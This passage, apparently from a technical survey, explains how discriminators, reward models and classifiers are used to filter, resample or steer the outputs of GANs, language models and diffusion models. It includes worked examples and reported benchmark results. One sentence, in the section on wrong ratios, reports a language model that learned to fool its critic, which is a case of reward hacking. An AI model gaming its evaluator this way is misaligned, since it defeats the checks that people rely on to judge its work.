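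Such a chain normally needs a warm-up period before its output can be trusted. Turner and colleagues avoided this by starting each chain from a real photograph, which is already a sample from the right distribution. If the sampler has accepted no candidates by the end of the chain, it starts again from a generated image, so it never returns the photograph. They acknowledged that restarting could in theory bias the result, and they used long chains to make restarts rare. In one test, most of the improvement came in the first 100 rounds, with smaller gains up to about 400.

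The acceptance rule requires a calibrated discriminator. Suppose the discriminator is overconfident and doubles every logit. It still separates dogs from cats as well as before, but doubling a logit squares the density ratio, so the ratios become 0.39 for cats and 6.25 for dogs. The chance that a cat replaces a dog falls from 1/4 to 1/16, and the output ends up with 80% dogs, which reverses the original error. Discriminator rejection sampling would produce the same error.

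Turner and colleagues' correction curve raised the Inception Score of the early convolutional GAN on CIFAR-10 from 3.11 with the raw discriminator to 3.38. Without filtering, the score was 2.88. Calibration also raised the score for discriminator rejection sampling from 2.98 to 3.07. *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* points out that the method doesn't suit one variant, MMD-GAN, because MMD-GAN's discriminator outputs a reconstructed image instead of a score. Calibration also only rescales scores, so it can't separate a good image from a flawed one if the discriminator gives both the same score.

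Automatic measures can miss what people notice, so Turner and colleagues also asked five people to label high-resolution faces as warped or acceptable. The test paired 16 faces from a progressive GAN with 16 that the sampler had selected from the same sequence of images. Only the unfiltered face was warped in five pairs, and there were no pairs where only the selected face was warped. The difference is statistically significant, but 16 pairs is a very small test.

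### Fixing the number of rejections

In practice people decide how long they are willing to wait. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, started from that limit. Let K be the number of samples the generator may draw, on average, for each one the sampler keeps. Their rule accepts an image with probability

a(x) = min(1, c × r(x) / M)

where c is at least 1 and is chosen to make the average acceptance probability 1/K. If K is as large as M, then c = 1 and this is ordinary rejection sampling.

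With K = 2, the sampler in the cat and dog example must keep half of what it draws, so c must be 1.5. Cats are then accepted with probability 0.375 and dogs with probability 1. The output is 60% cats, compared with 80% before filtering and 50% in the real data. When there are many kinds of image, those with acceptance probabilities below the cap of 1 end up in the right proportions relative to each other, while those that hit the cap remain too rare. The γ adjustment changes the proportions among all kinds of image.

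Verine and colleagues proved that, for a finite set of possible images, no other rejection rule with the same budget brings the output closer to the real distribution. The result holds when closeness is measured by any f-divergence, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They acknowledged that Grover and colleagues had used the same rule in 2018 as a natural approximation, without proving it optimal.

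They tested the budgeted rule on the grid of 25 clusters, setting each sampler to keep about 40% of its draws. Precision, the share of generated points close to a cluster, was 55.8% without filtering. It rose to 92.5% with the budgeted rule, 89.9% with discriminator rejection sampling and 90.0% with the Metropolis-Hastings GAN. The last method took 6.38 seconds to produce 2,500 points, while the other two took less than half a second. But to meet the budget, it ran for only two rounds, far fewer than Turner and colleagues recommend, so the comparison is weak evidence of its quality when time is plentiful.

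The rule also works with other kinds of generator. Verine and colleagues applied it to the finished images of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, using a separately trained classifier as the discriminator. The FID fell from 1.97 to 1.58 when they kept half the images. Keeping only a quarter barely lowered it further, to 1.57.

Developers who plan to filter a generator's output can train the generator with that in mind. A generator that covers all the data but makes some bad images is then more useful than one that makes only good images of a few kinds, because filtering can remove the bad ones. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Verine and colleagues trained a GAN with and without the rejection rule in its loss, then filtered both outputs with K = 2. The FID was 5.42 with the rule and 6.33 without it. On CIFAR-10, the rule improved the FID from 11.18 to 8.98, but a GAN trained with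 the older hinge loss and filtered the same way did slightly better, at 8.43.

K is an average, so an unlucky run may take much longer. *Uniform Race* (2026) studies samplers with a fixed maximum budget. One existing scheme it analyses uses part of the budget to estimate the scale of the ratios and the rest to test candidates. If it rejects them all, it returns a fresh, untested sample. Its errors therefore come from capped acceptance probabilities and from runs in which it rejects every candidate. *Jackpot* (2026) applies the budgeted rule during reinforcement learning to single tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. It doesn't need a discriminator because it compares two language models, which both output the probability of each token.

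### Resampling a language model's text

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, used a detector of machine-written text to improve a language model. An ordinary language model chooses one token at a time and can't revise a choice when it turns out badly. A detector can read the whole passage. Deng and colleagues combined the two as

P(x) ∝ P_LM(x) × e^(−E(x))

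where P_LM(x) is the probability that the language model gives to passage x, and E(x) is the passage's energy. They kept the language model fixed and trained the energy function to separate human-written continuations from the model's own. Since low energy means "human", −E(x) is the detector's logit. For an ideal detector it equals the log density ratio, and multiplying P_LM by that ratio gives the distribution of human text.

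Their sampler draws a pool of continuations from the language model, gives each a weight of e^(−E), and picks one at random in proportion to the weights, instead of accepting or rejecting passages one by one. The size of the pool determines how well this works. With pictures from the cat and dog generator, a pool of one would return a cat 80% of the time, a pool of two about 70%, and a very large pool close to 50%. For their tests with human readers, Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 samples and limited the language model to the ten most likely tokens at each step. This limit improves the pool but removes the guarantee that a large enough pool yields exact samples.

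Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On news text, the language model alone had a perplexity of 17.57. Adding a detector with about as many parameters, which read only from left to right, lowered this to an estimated 15.6. But a single language model as large as the pair did almost as well, at 15.74. With a smaller detector that read in both directions, perplexity fell to 14.6. The advantage over a larger language model thus seems to come from reading finished text in both directions, which a model that writes from left to right can't do.

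People also slightly preferred the resampled text. They chose continuations from the system with the smaller two-way detector over the original language model's 56% of the time, and over the larger language model's 58% of the time. They preferred human writing to the strongest system's text 55% of the time.

Deng and colleagues acknowledged that the detector's training loss treats human and machine text symmetrically, so the detector can succeed by learning the features of either, and machine text has the simpler structure. They concluded that resampling mostly makes the worst passages less likely. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, groups their model with several later energy-based models, including one that applies a similar correction to unfinished text in a diffusion model.

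### Choosing the best of several candidates

Recent work on language models more often scores a fixed number of candidates and returns the one with the highest score. This is simple and takes little compute, but it doesn't reproduce the real distribution. If the cat and dog generator drew 16 pictures and a perfect discriminator picked the best, the result would be a dog unless all 16 were cats, which happens less than 3% of the time. Picking the highest score therefore makes more sense for tasks where some answers are better than others, such as mathematics, than for tasks where the output should be varied.

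*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward from expert examples of written reasoning by adversarial training, then uses it after training to rank 16 attempts at each problem. The top-ranked attempt was correct more often than a randomly chosen one in 26 of 27 settings. Random choice is a weak baseline, however. Taking the most common answer became more effective as the number of candidates grew, and the best method overall was a majority vote weighted by the reward.

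*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained two simple classifiers, one for answers to adults and one for answers to children, to separate answers by GPT-5.1, which served as the demonstrations, from answers by a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. Given one answer of each kind, the classifier for adults would score the demonstration higher 83% of the time, and the one for children 91%. Yet when the classifiers chose the best of 16 answers by the smaller model, the chosen answer beat a random one in only 54.1% of the comparisons that weren't ties for adults and 62.7% for children. The result for adults is too close to 50% to rule out chance.

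The paper attributes this to a difference between the two tasks. The classifier learned to tell answers from different sources apart, but ranking requires it to distinguish between answers from the same source to the same question. A feature that identifies the smaller model in every answer is very useful for detection but useless for choosing between that model's answers.

*VFScale* (2025) found a similar gap when scoring maze solutions. A separately trained verifier had a correlation of 0.99 with the true scores, but using it to choose among candidates raised performance only from 0.27 to 0.36 at best. Performance reached 0.69 with the generating model's own energy function. The paper attributes the verifier's failure to small differences among good candidates, which hardly affect the overall correlation but determine which candidate is chosen. This verifier predicted solution quality,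 not whether data was real or generated, so the problem isn't specific to discriminators.

Some new image generators filter their output without a discriminator. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) passes each generated image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and discards images that change a lot in the process. The autoencoder reproduces familiar kinds of images faithfully, so a large change suggests a defective sample.

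### Missing images and wrong ratios

All these methods only select from what the generator produces. If the generator never made a dog, no acceptance rule could put one in the output. If it made one dog in every 1,000 pictures, a perfect discriminator could still restore the balance, but M would be 500, so the sampler would have to draw 500 pictures for each one it kept. Turner and colleagues demonstrated such a case with a perfect discriminator and a generator that lacked one of four clusters. Their sampler rebuilt most of the cluster from the few generated points that fell inside it, whereas discriminator rejection sampling with the γ adjustment missed it completely.

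Errors in the estimated ratio carry over to the output. If the discriminator overestimates the ratio for one kind of image by a factor of two, exact rejection sampling with that estimate returns that kind twice as often as it should, relative to other kinds. Picking the highest-scoring candidate is worse in this respect because it favours whichever candidates the discriminator overrates. A generator trained against the discriminator can also learn to exploit such errors. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a language model trained against a critic of its answers learned to cycle through patterns that fooled the critic for a while. A frozen generator can't adapt like this, which is an advantage of filtering after training.

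Lee, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Diagnosing GAN*, warned that rejection improves image quality but reduces diversity, and may worsen bias against small groups in the data. Rejection helped the underrepresented dogs in the cat and dog example because those dogs were flawless. But GANs often make poor images of rare groups, and a poor image has a low density ratio because few real photographs look like it. The sampler then rejects many of the few images the generator makes of such a group.

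The ratio is also harder to estimate for rare groups. Lee and colleagues trained a GAN on handwritten digits, 90% red and 10% green, and recorded the discriminator's estimated log ratio for each training image over many steps. The estimates varied more for green digits (average variance 0.186) than for red ones (0.077). Lee and colleagues used this instability to choose which real images to show the GAN more often during training. Unlike rejection, this can teach the generator to make images it has been leaving out.

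The discriminator scores complete images in discriminator rejection sampling, its budgeted version and the Metropolis-Hastings GAN, and complete passages with their prompts in residual energy-based models. It runs at inference time, before the user receives anything. A rule uses the scores to decide which candidate to return, and the scores don't go back to the generator.

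## Can a discriminator steer the hidden variables a sample is made from?

Rejection leaves every image as the generator made it, but a discriminator's gradient also shows which small changes to an image would raise its score. Backpropagating this gradient through the generator shows how to change the latent variable z that produced the image. A sampler can then adjust z, generate a new image and repeat.

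If the sampler only moved towards the highest score, many starting points could end at the same few images. To keep its output varied and in the right proportions, it needs a rule for how far to follow the gradient and how much randomness to add, which energy-based models provide.

### Energy and Langevin sampling

An energy-based model assigns a number E(x), the energy, to every possible state x. The energy determines how probable the state is:

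p(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z

Lowering the energy by 1 makes a state about 2.7 times as probable. Z is the total of e^(−E(x)) over all states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are far too many possible images to compute Z, and the formula doesn't show how to draw a sample.

Langevin dynamics draws samples without Z. It starts from some state and repeats one update many times:

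x_new = x − (ε/2) × ∇E(x) + √ε × n

Here ∇E(x) is the gradient of the energy, ε is a small step size, and n is fresh noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Z is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The gradient term moves the state towards lower energy. The noise sometimes moves it back to higher energy, so the chain also visits less probable states, roughly in proportion to their probability.

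*Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) uses this method to generate images. It credits Welling and Teh with showing that the method is exact only when the number of steps grows without limit while the step size shrinks to zero. In practice, samplers stop much earlier. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) runs a fixed number of steps, tunes the step size and the noise separately, and calls the resulting sampler "efficient but biased".

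### One energy from two networks

*Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model* (Che, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied Langevin dynamics to GANs. If ℓ(x) is an ideal discriminator's logit, then p_data(x) = p_g(x) × e^(ℓ(x)), so the real data have the energy −log p_g(x) − ℓ(x). This energy is no use for sampling images directly, because nobody can compute p_g, and a chain that moves through pixel space would take too long.

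Che and colleagues solved both problems by working with z instead. Imagine rejection sampling on latent vectors, where the sampler draws z from its usual distribution p₀ and accepts it with a probability proportional to e^(ℓ(G(z))). The accepted vectors have a density proportional to p₀(z) × e^(ℓ(G(z))). Accepting z amounts to accepting the image G(z), so the images made from these vectors follow the real distribution. Taking the negative logarithm of the density gives the energy

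E(z) = −log p₀(z) − ℓ(G(z))

up to a constant. (Che and colleagues write d for the logit ℓ.) The unknown p_g has disappeared, and p₀ is a simple distribution that the developers chose themselves. The first term keeps z among the vectors the generator normally receives, and the second draws it towards vectors that produce realistic images. The method, discriminator driven latent sampling (DDLS), draws a random z, runs Langevin dynamics on this energy, and passes the final z through the generator.

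The images follow the real distribution exactly only if the discriminator is ideal for this generator and the Langevin chain runs in the limit of tiny steps and unlimited time. The generator and the data must also cover the same set of images, which is not true of an ordinary GAN. A small colour photograph in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, while a typical latent vector has 128. The generator's images therefore form a surface of at most 128 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space, and most real photographs lie off it.

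Che and colleagues address this by adding a little random noise to the generator's output and to the data. They treat the noise on the output as extra latent variables, which the sampler can adjust along with z. This can correct images that are slightly off, but they describe it as only a partial solution when the generator has missed whole kinds of image. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) describes the same limit in a related design, the generalized energy-based model, whose energy function corrects the distribution only within the surface the generator has learned.

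### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the generator outputs z itself, so that generated samples have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The real data are also normal with variance 1, but their mean is 1. The ideal logit is the difference between the two log densities:

ℓ(x) = −(x − 1)²/2 + x²/2 = x − 1/2

It is zero at 0.5, halfway between the two means. Since −log p₀(z) is z²/2 plus a constant, the energy is

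E(z) = z²/2 − (z − 1/2) + constant = (z − 1)²/2 + constant

This is the energy of a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, so the corrected latent distribution matches the real data.

In one Langevin step from z = 0 with ε = 0.1, the gradient of the energy is z − 1 = −1, so the gradient term moves z up by 0.05. The noise term is √0.1 × n, or about 0.316n. The new z is 0.05 + 0.158 = 0.208 if n is 0.5, and 0.05 − 0.158 = −0.108 if n is −0.5.

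A single step is thus mostly noise, but the small upward pull accumulates. Over many chains that start at 0, the average reaches 0.40 after 10 steps and 0.92 after 50. The variance settles at about 1.026 instead of 1 because the step size is finite.

Without the noise, every chain would end at exactly 1. Without the p₀ term, z would increase forever, because the logit rises at the same rate everywhere. If the discriminator were overconfident and doubled every logit, the samples would have a mean of 2, so DDLS needs calibrated scores as much as rejection does. DDLS does have an advantage over exact rejection, which is impossible here because the density ratio has no maximum.

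### What DDLS achieved in 2020

Che and colleagues applied DDLS to already-trained GANs. DCGAN is an early convolutional GAN, and SN-GAN limits how steeply the discriminator's score can change. The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) also limits the slope, but its discriminator outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability.

| Model and dataset | Measure | Generator alone | With DDLS |
|---|---|---|---|
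| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score | 2.88 | 3.68 |
| WGAN, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score | 3.07 | 3.61 |
| SN-GAN, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score | 8.22 | 9.09 |
| SN-GAN, CIFAR-10 | FID | 21.7 | 15.42 |
| DCGAN, CelebA | Inception Score | 2.33 | 3.37 |
| WGAN, CelebA | Inception Score | 2.79 | 3.09 |
| SN-GAN, ImageNet | Inception Score | 36.8 | 40.2 |

For the DCGAN on CIFAR-10, DDLS outperformed both rejection sampling and the Metropolis-Hastings GAN. On the grid of 25 clusters, it placed 98% of points close to a cluster centre, compared with 90% for rejection sampling. The SN-GAN result came close to the FID of 14.73 achieved by BigGAN, a larger model that also uses class labels. These figures are now of historical interest, since the diffusion model that Verine and colleagues later used did far better on CIFAR-10 even without filtering.

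The CelebA scores are weak evidence, because the Inception Score rewards images that cover many classes and CelebA contains only faces. Che and colleagues called the ImageNet experiment preliminary and gave no FID for it. They ran DDLS chains of up to 1,000 steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through both networks, yet they presented DDLS as much faster than the Metropolis-Hastings GAN.

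The theory doesn't fully cover the WGAN results either, because a WGAN's score is not a log density ratio. In a counterexample from Che and colleagues, the generator always outputs −1 and the real data always equal some positive number a. An ideal WGAN discriminator is then D(x) = x, whatever a is, so the score gives the direction in which samples should move, but not how far. They argued that WGAN training still approximately fits an energy-based model, which makes DDLS a reasonable approximation for WGANs.

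### Moving each sample a short way

A year earlier, Tanaka (2019), in *Discriminator optimal transport*, had used the gradient in a different way. Optimal transport is the problem of turning one distribution into another while moving the samples as short a distance as possible. Under certain assumptions, an ideal WGAN discriminator determines where each sample should go. Tanaka's latent version starts from a vector z₀ and looks for the z that minimises

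‖z − z₀‖ − D(G(z)) / k

The first term is the distance from the starting point, and the second rewards a higher score. Tanaka estimated the constant k, the steepest rate at which the score changes with z, from random pairs of latent vectors. In the counterexample, with k = 1, the two terms together give the same value for every destination from −1 upwards, so they can't determine where to stop. In practice, Tanaka took 10 to 20 small steps on the smaller datasets, which keeps each sample near its start.

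Tanaka first tried changing the sample directly. This worked for points in two dimensions, but on photographs it produced meaningless noise, much like the tiny changes that fool image classifiers. Changing the hidden variables, z, kept the shape of the image and cleaned it up, because the result was still an output of the generator.

Latent transport lowered the FID of an SN-GAN on CIFAR-10 from 20.74 to 15.78. On STL-10, another set of small photographs, the FID fell from 41.18 to 34.84. On ImageNet, it improved by only about one point in each of four trials, from roughly 43.5 to 42.5, and the settings needed tuning.

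Tanaka also combined one generator with five discriminators, most of which had been trained against other generators. The FID fell from 25.78 without a discriminator to between 21.07 and 24.47 with one. A discriminator trained against another generator estimates the density ratio for the wrong generator, so its gradient must carry some information about realistic images in general.

Ansari, Ang and Soh (2020), in *Refining Deep Generative Models via Discriminator Gradient Flow*, treated both DDLS and Tanaka's method as special cases of a more general scheme, DG*f*low. They imagined the whole distribution of samples flowing downhill towards the real distribution, with the distance between the two as the height. In the version that measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, each latent vector follows

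z_new = z + η × ∇ℓ(G(z)) + √(2ηγ) × n

where η is the step size and γ sets the amount of noise, which can be zero. Unlike DDLS, this update doesn't use the gradient of log p₀. It therefore still works when p₀ is a uniform distribution and z drifts outside its range, where the DDLS gradient is undefined.

The density ratio should change as the samples move, but the discriminator keeps estimating the ratio for the original generator. Ansari and colleagues call this a "stale" estimate. In the one-dimensional example without noise, every step adds η to z. With η = 0.1, the samples have the correct mean of 1 after ten steps, but a mean of 2 after twenty. With an up-to-date ratio, the samples would slow down as their mean approached 1. Ansari and colleagues left open how to update the ratio efficiently and when to stop. They noted that long runs can also change an image's colours or the orientation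 of the object in it.

In short runs on CIFAR-10, DG*f*low lowered the FID of an SN-GAN with a larger network from 14.10 to 9.62 and raised its Inception Score from 8.38 to 9.35. It also helped models without a suitable discriminator. For these, Ansari and colleagues used a discriminator from another GAN and trained a second classifier to correct for the difference between the two generators. The FID of MMD-GAN, which calibration could not handle, fell from 41.98 to 36.75, and that of Glow, a generator trained without any discriminator, fell from 100.5 to 79.02.

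### Rewards in place of the discriminator

Work from 2026 applies the same mathematics to newer generators that make an image in one or a few steps. It usually replaces the discriminator with a reward model, which might predict how much people will like an image or how well it matches the prompt. *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026) targets a starting-noise distribution proportional to p(z) × e^(r(G(z))/λ), where r is the reward and λ controls its strength. This is the DDLS distribution with r/λ in place of the logit. Because a reward is not a log density ratio, even perfect sampling wouldn't reproduce the real data.

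Strong optimisation can also exploit the reward model's errors. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) describes how the latent vector can drift away from the normal noise the generator was trained on, which raises the score but fills the image with artifacts. A soft penalty on unusual vectors, such as the −log p₀ term in DDLS, may not be enough to prevent this.

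Two other papers use the reward model during training, so that it isn't needed to make images afterwards. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) trains a second model to turn ordinary noise into noise from which a frozen generator makes high-reward outputs. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) learns a correction to the noise from reward scores alone, without gradients. It also applies this method to a one-step GAN, but the only evidence it gives for that case is example images.

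### Changing activations inside the generator

The latent vector is only the first of a generator's internal states. Each layer computes a set of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next. In *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu, Kothari and Alahi use the discriminator's gradient to change the activations at one chosen layer. The weights of both networks stay fixed while the sampler works:

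1. The generator makes an image from a random z.
2. The discriminator scores the image. If the score has reached a set threshold, the sampler returns the image.
3. Otherwise, the program calculates how each activation h at the chosen layer affects the generator's loss, −log D, and changes h to h − λ∇(−log D), where λ is the step size.
4. The later layers of the generator turn the changed activations into a new image, and the process returns to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

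The choice of layer affects how efficient sampling is and which images it can produce. Changing z is efficient because z is small, but it can only lead to images the generator could already make. Changing pixels removes that limit but may take many more steps. Activations in a middle layer can take combinations of values that no z would produce, so changing them can lead to new images while the later layers still generate much of the image. On handwritten digits, changes at the output were small and local, while changes near the input altered the whole digit. Changes in a middle layer repaired local defects in some digits and reshaped others that were far from realistic.

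The threshold in step 2 depends on the purpose. If only quality matters, Liu and colleagues suggest the median score of real images. If variety matters too, the sampler can stop at random, so that some images receive few changes.

This method makes the stale-estimate problem worse, because the discriminator was never trained on the images that the changed activations produce. It may give a poor image a high score because the original generator would almost never have made it. Liu and colleagues therefore train the discriminator further before use to tell real images from refined ones, alternating this training with more refinement, which they call discriminator shaping. On the digits, an unshaped discriminator failed to remove small defects and added noise, while a shaped one produced visibly better digits. Shaping also changes what the score measures, since the discriminator now compares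 real images with refined ones.

In a test on artificial points, 90% of the data came from two clusters and 10% from six others. A GAN that stopped training early made poor points and covered the clusters incompletely, and one that trained for longer lost some clusters altogether. Rejection sampling and the Metropolis-Hastings GAN removed most of the early generator's bad points but could not restore the right distribution. Refinement with a shaped discriminator, followed by a rejection step, recovered all eight clusters. But the sampler moved the points themselves, so the experiment doesn't test changes to hidden activations.

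In their image experiments, Liu and colleagues used the discriminator to refine a middle layer of the generator, with up to 50 rounds in a DCGAN and 16 in SAGAN, a GAN with attention layers. The FID improved at every stage of training they tested, on CIFAR-10 and CelebA for DCGAN and on ImageNet for SAGAN. They also refined the output of CycleGAN, which turns photographs of horses into zebras. Rejection doesn't help there, because CycleGAN makes only one output for each photograph. Refinement mostly changed the stripes and left the background alone.

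Unlike DDLS, collaborative sampling has no theoretical guarantee that its refined images follow the real distribution, even with an ideal discriminator, because its updates contain no noise and no p₀ term. The optional rejection step is meant to correct this, but it assumes that refined samples are independent of one another and that the discriminator is ideal. To check the discriminator, Liu and colleagues recommend the Brier score, the average squared difference between its output and the correct label of 1 or 0. On the artificial data, the Brier score correlated at 0.77 with the effect of rejection on the overall error, compared with 0.07 for the Z statistic that Turner and colleagues used.

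### Changing a state and reading it

Collaborative sampling changes the generator's activations, but the discriminator takes only the finished image as input. The chain rule gives the gradient at the hidden layer by multiplying each pixel's effect on the score, which comes from the discriminator, by each activation's effect on that pixel, which comes from the generator.

Two hidden states that produce the same output must receive the same score from the discriminator, but the gradients used to correct them can differ. Suppose the hidden state is a single number h, and the remaining layers output its square. Then h = 2 and h = −2 both produce an output of 4, so they receive the same score. If the score rises by 1 for each unit of output, its gradient with respect to h is 2h, which is +4 at h = 2 and −4 at h = −2.

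Some classifiers do take latent variables as input. The joint discriminators of 2016 received an image together with its latent vector. *A Contrastive Learning Approach for Training Variational Autoencoder Priors* (2020) trains a classifier on latent vectors alone, to distinguish the vectors an encoder assigns to real data from random draws. The classifier's output gives a density ratio for each latent vector, which the model uses to make the random draws more like the encoded vectors. If h were the latent variable in the small example, this classifier could score 2 and −2 differently.

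Another design changes the generator's internal activations without using gradients at inference time. *Adversarial Feedback Loop* (Shama, Mechrez and colleagues, 2018) adds small networks, called feedback modules, between the discriminator and the generator. After the generator makes an image, the discriminator processes it, and the modules turn the discriminator's activations into corrections for the generator's activations. The generator then makes the image again. In one version, the modules also receive the generator activations they correct, but they output only a correction, with no separate assessment of whether those activations are reliable.

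On CIFAR-10, the feedback raised the Inception Score of a DCGAN from 6.64 to 7.02 and that of an SN-GAN from 7.42 to 7.73. On CelebA, the best setting lowered a DCGAN's FID from 24.17 to 17.32. When Shama and colleagues gave the modules the discriminator's activations for a different image, a WGAN's Inception Score fell to 5.76, below its score of 6.68 without feedback. It fell to 3.44 when they replaced the activations with random numbers. The corrections therefore depend on the image the discriminator has just processed. *Cross-View Panorama Image Synthesis* (2022) later used a similar loop to turn aerial photographs into street-level panoramas.

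At inference time, DDLS, discriminator optimal transport, DG*f*low and collaborative sampling run the discriminator once on each complete version of the image. They backpropagate the gradient of its score through the frozen generator to the latent vector or to one layer's activations, and use it to produce the next version.

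## Can a judge guide a sample while it is still being made?

A GAN makes an image in one pass, so its discriminator has nothing to score until the image is complete. Diffusion models build an image over tens or hundreds of steps, and some text and image generators fill in a blank grid a few pieces at a time. In both cases, a judge can score the unfinished sample and influence the remaining steps.

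### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training starts from real images and destroys them with noise. If x₀ is a real image and n is random noise from a normal distribution, the noisy version at step t is

x_t = a_t × x₀ + √(1 − a_t²) × n

The number a_t falls from about 1 to about 0 as t increases, so the image gradually disappears. A network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise n. Its training loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the true noise.

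If a pixel has the value 0.5, with a_t = 0.8 and n = 1, its noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network correctly predicts n = 1, subtracting 0.6 and dividing by 0.8 gives back 0.5. Usually, though, many combinations of image and noise could have produced the same noisy picture, and the squared loss makes the network predict the average of the possible noise values. Under heavy noise, the clean image recovered in one step is therefore a blur of many possible images.

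The predicted noise also tells the sampler which way to move. If p_t is the distribution of real images at noise level t, then

∇ log p_t(x_t) = −(predicted noise) / √(1 − a_t²)

for a perfectly trained network. This gradient points towards more probable noisy images. Researchers call it the score, but it has nothing to do with a discriminator's score, so "denoising direction" is a less confusing name.

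The sampler starts each new image from pure noise. At each step it removes a little of the predicted noise and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. This resembles Langevin sampling on a series of less and less noisy distributions, except that the network supplies the gradient directly, without requiring an energy function.

### Steering towards a class with a classifier

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a second network to steer this process. Suppose you want a picture of a corgi, and y stands for that class. By Bayes' rule, p(x_t | y) is proportional to p(x_t) × p(y | x_t), so

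∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right and an image classifier supplies the second. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on images at every noise level, with t as an extra input, because the sampler works mostly with noisy images and an ordinary classifier has only learned from clean ones.

Their sampler draws each new image from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance Σ, both of which come from the diffusion model. The classifier's gradient g = ∇ log p(y | x_t) moves the mean to

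μ + s × Σ × g

where s is the guidance scale. The shift comes from completing a square. Over a small step, log p(y | x) is close to a straight line with slope g, and in one dimension

−(x − μ)² / (2Σ) + g(x − μ) = −(x − μ − Σg)² / (2Σ) + constant

which is the logarithm of a normal distribution with the shifted mean.

A scale of s = 1 corresponds to Bayes' rule. When Dhariwal and Nichol tried this with a diffusion model trained without labels, the classifier gave the final images about a 50% probability of belonging to the right class, but the images didn't look like that class. Increasing the scale fixed the problem. The scale effectively raises p(y | x) to the power s, so an image that the classifier considers twice as likely to be a corgi gets 1,024 times the weight at s = 10, instead of twice.

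They measured the effect on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels. Precision here is the share of generated images that fall within the region covered by real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region covered by generated ones.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | none | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
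| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | none | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Stronger guidance raises precision but lowers recall, and FID is best at an intermediate strength. The best FID, 4.59, beat the 6.95 of BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN at the time. The table also shows how rough the classifier's gradient is. With perfect networks, an unlabelled model guided at scale 1 would produce exactly the same images as a labelled model without guidance. In practice, their FIDs were 33.03 and 10.94, respectively.

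The classifier estimates which class an image belongs to, so it measures realism only indirectly. When the target class is corgi, it may score a corgi with five legs above a flawless photograph of a cat. Dhariwal and Nichol noted that their method needs labelled data, and suggested that future work could instead train models to predict whether a sample is real or generated.

The measured gains may also be misleading. Ho and Salimans (*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, 2022) pointed out that following a classifier's gradient looks like an adversarial attack, a small change to an image that fools a classifier. The Inception Score and FID both rely on image classifiers, so guidance might raise these scores without improving the images. Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could increase the guidance scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis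 with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) tried a classifier trained to resist such attacks, whose gradients correspond better to changes people can see. Human raters compared pairs of images made from the same class and random seed, and clearly preferred those made with the robust classifier.

### Guidance without a separate judge

Ho and Salimans went further and removed the classifier. They trained one diffusion model to work both with and without a class label by deleting the label from a random 10% or 20% of training examples. (Deleting it from half of them gave worse results.) At each step, the sampler runs the network twice and combines the predictions:

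guided prediction = (1 + w) × (prediction with label) − w × (prediction without label)

The formula exaggerates the difference the label makes. If the network predicts 0.6 for one pixel's noise with the label and 0.5 without it, then w = 3 gives 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Bayes' rule explains why this resembles classifier guidance. The probability p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) / p(x), so the gradient of its logarithm is the difference between the two denoising directions. This is again a ratio of probability densities, but it compares images of one class with images in general, whereas a GAN discriminator compares real images with generated ones. The method also doesn't give the sample a score. Ho and Salimans stress that the difference between two unconstrained network outputs is generally not the gradient of any classifier, which is why they think the method can't be an adversarial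 attack on one.

On ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, with 256 steps, classifier-free guidance with a weight of w = 0.3 improved the FID from 7.27 to 2.43. At w = 4 the Inception Score rose to 421, but the FID worsened to 21.53. Classifier guidance had reached an FID of 2.97 with about as many steps, but this comparison favors classifier-free guidance, which runs the large network twice per step. With half as many steps, which makes the computation more equal, its best FID was 3.02.

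*Generative Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says that classifier-free guidance gives much better output in practice than classifier guidance and is simpler to train. Classifier-free guidance, the most widely used form of guidance, has no separate judge.

### Correcting the model with a discriminator

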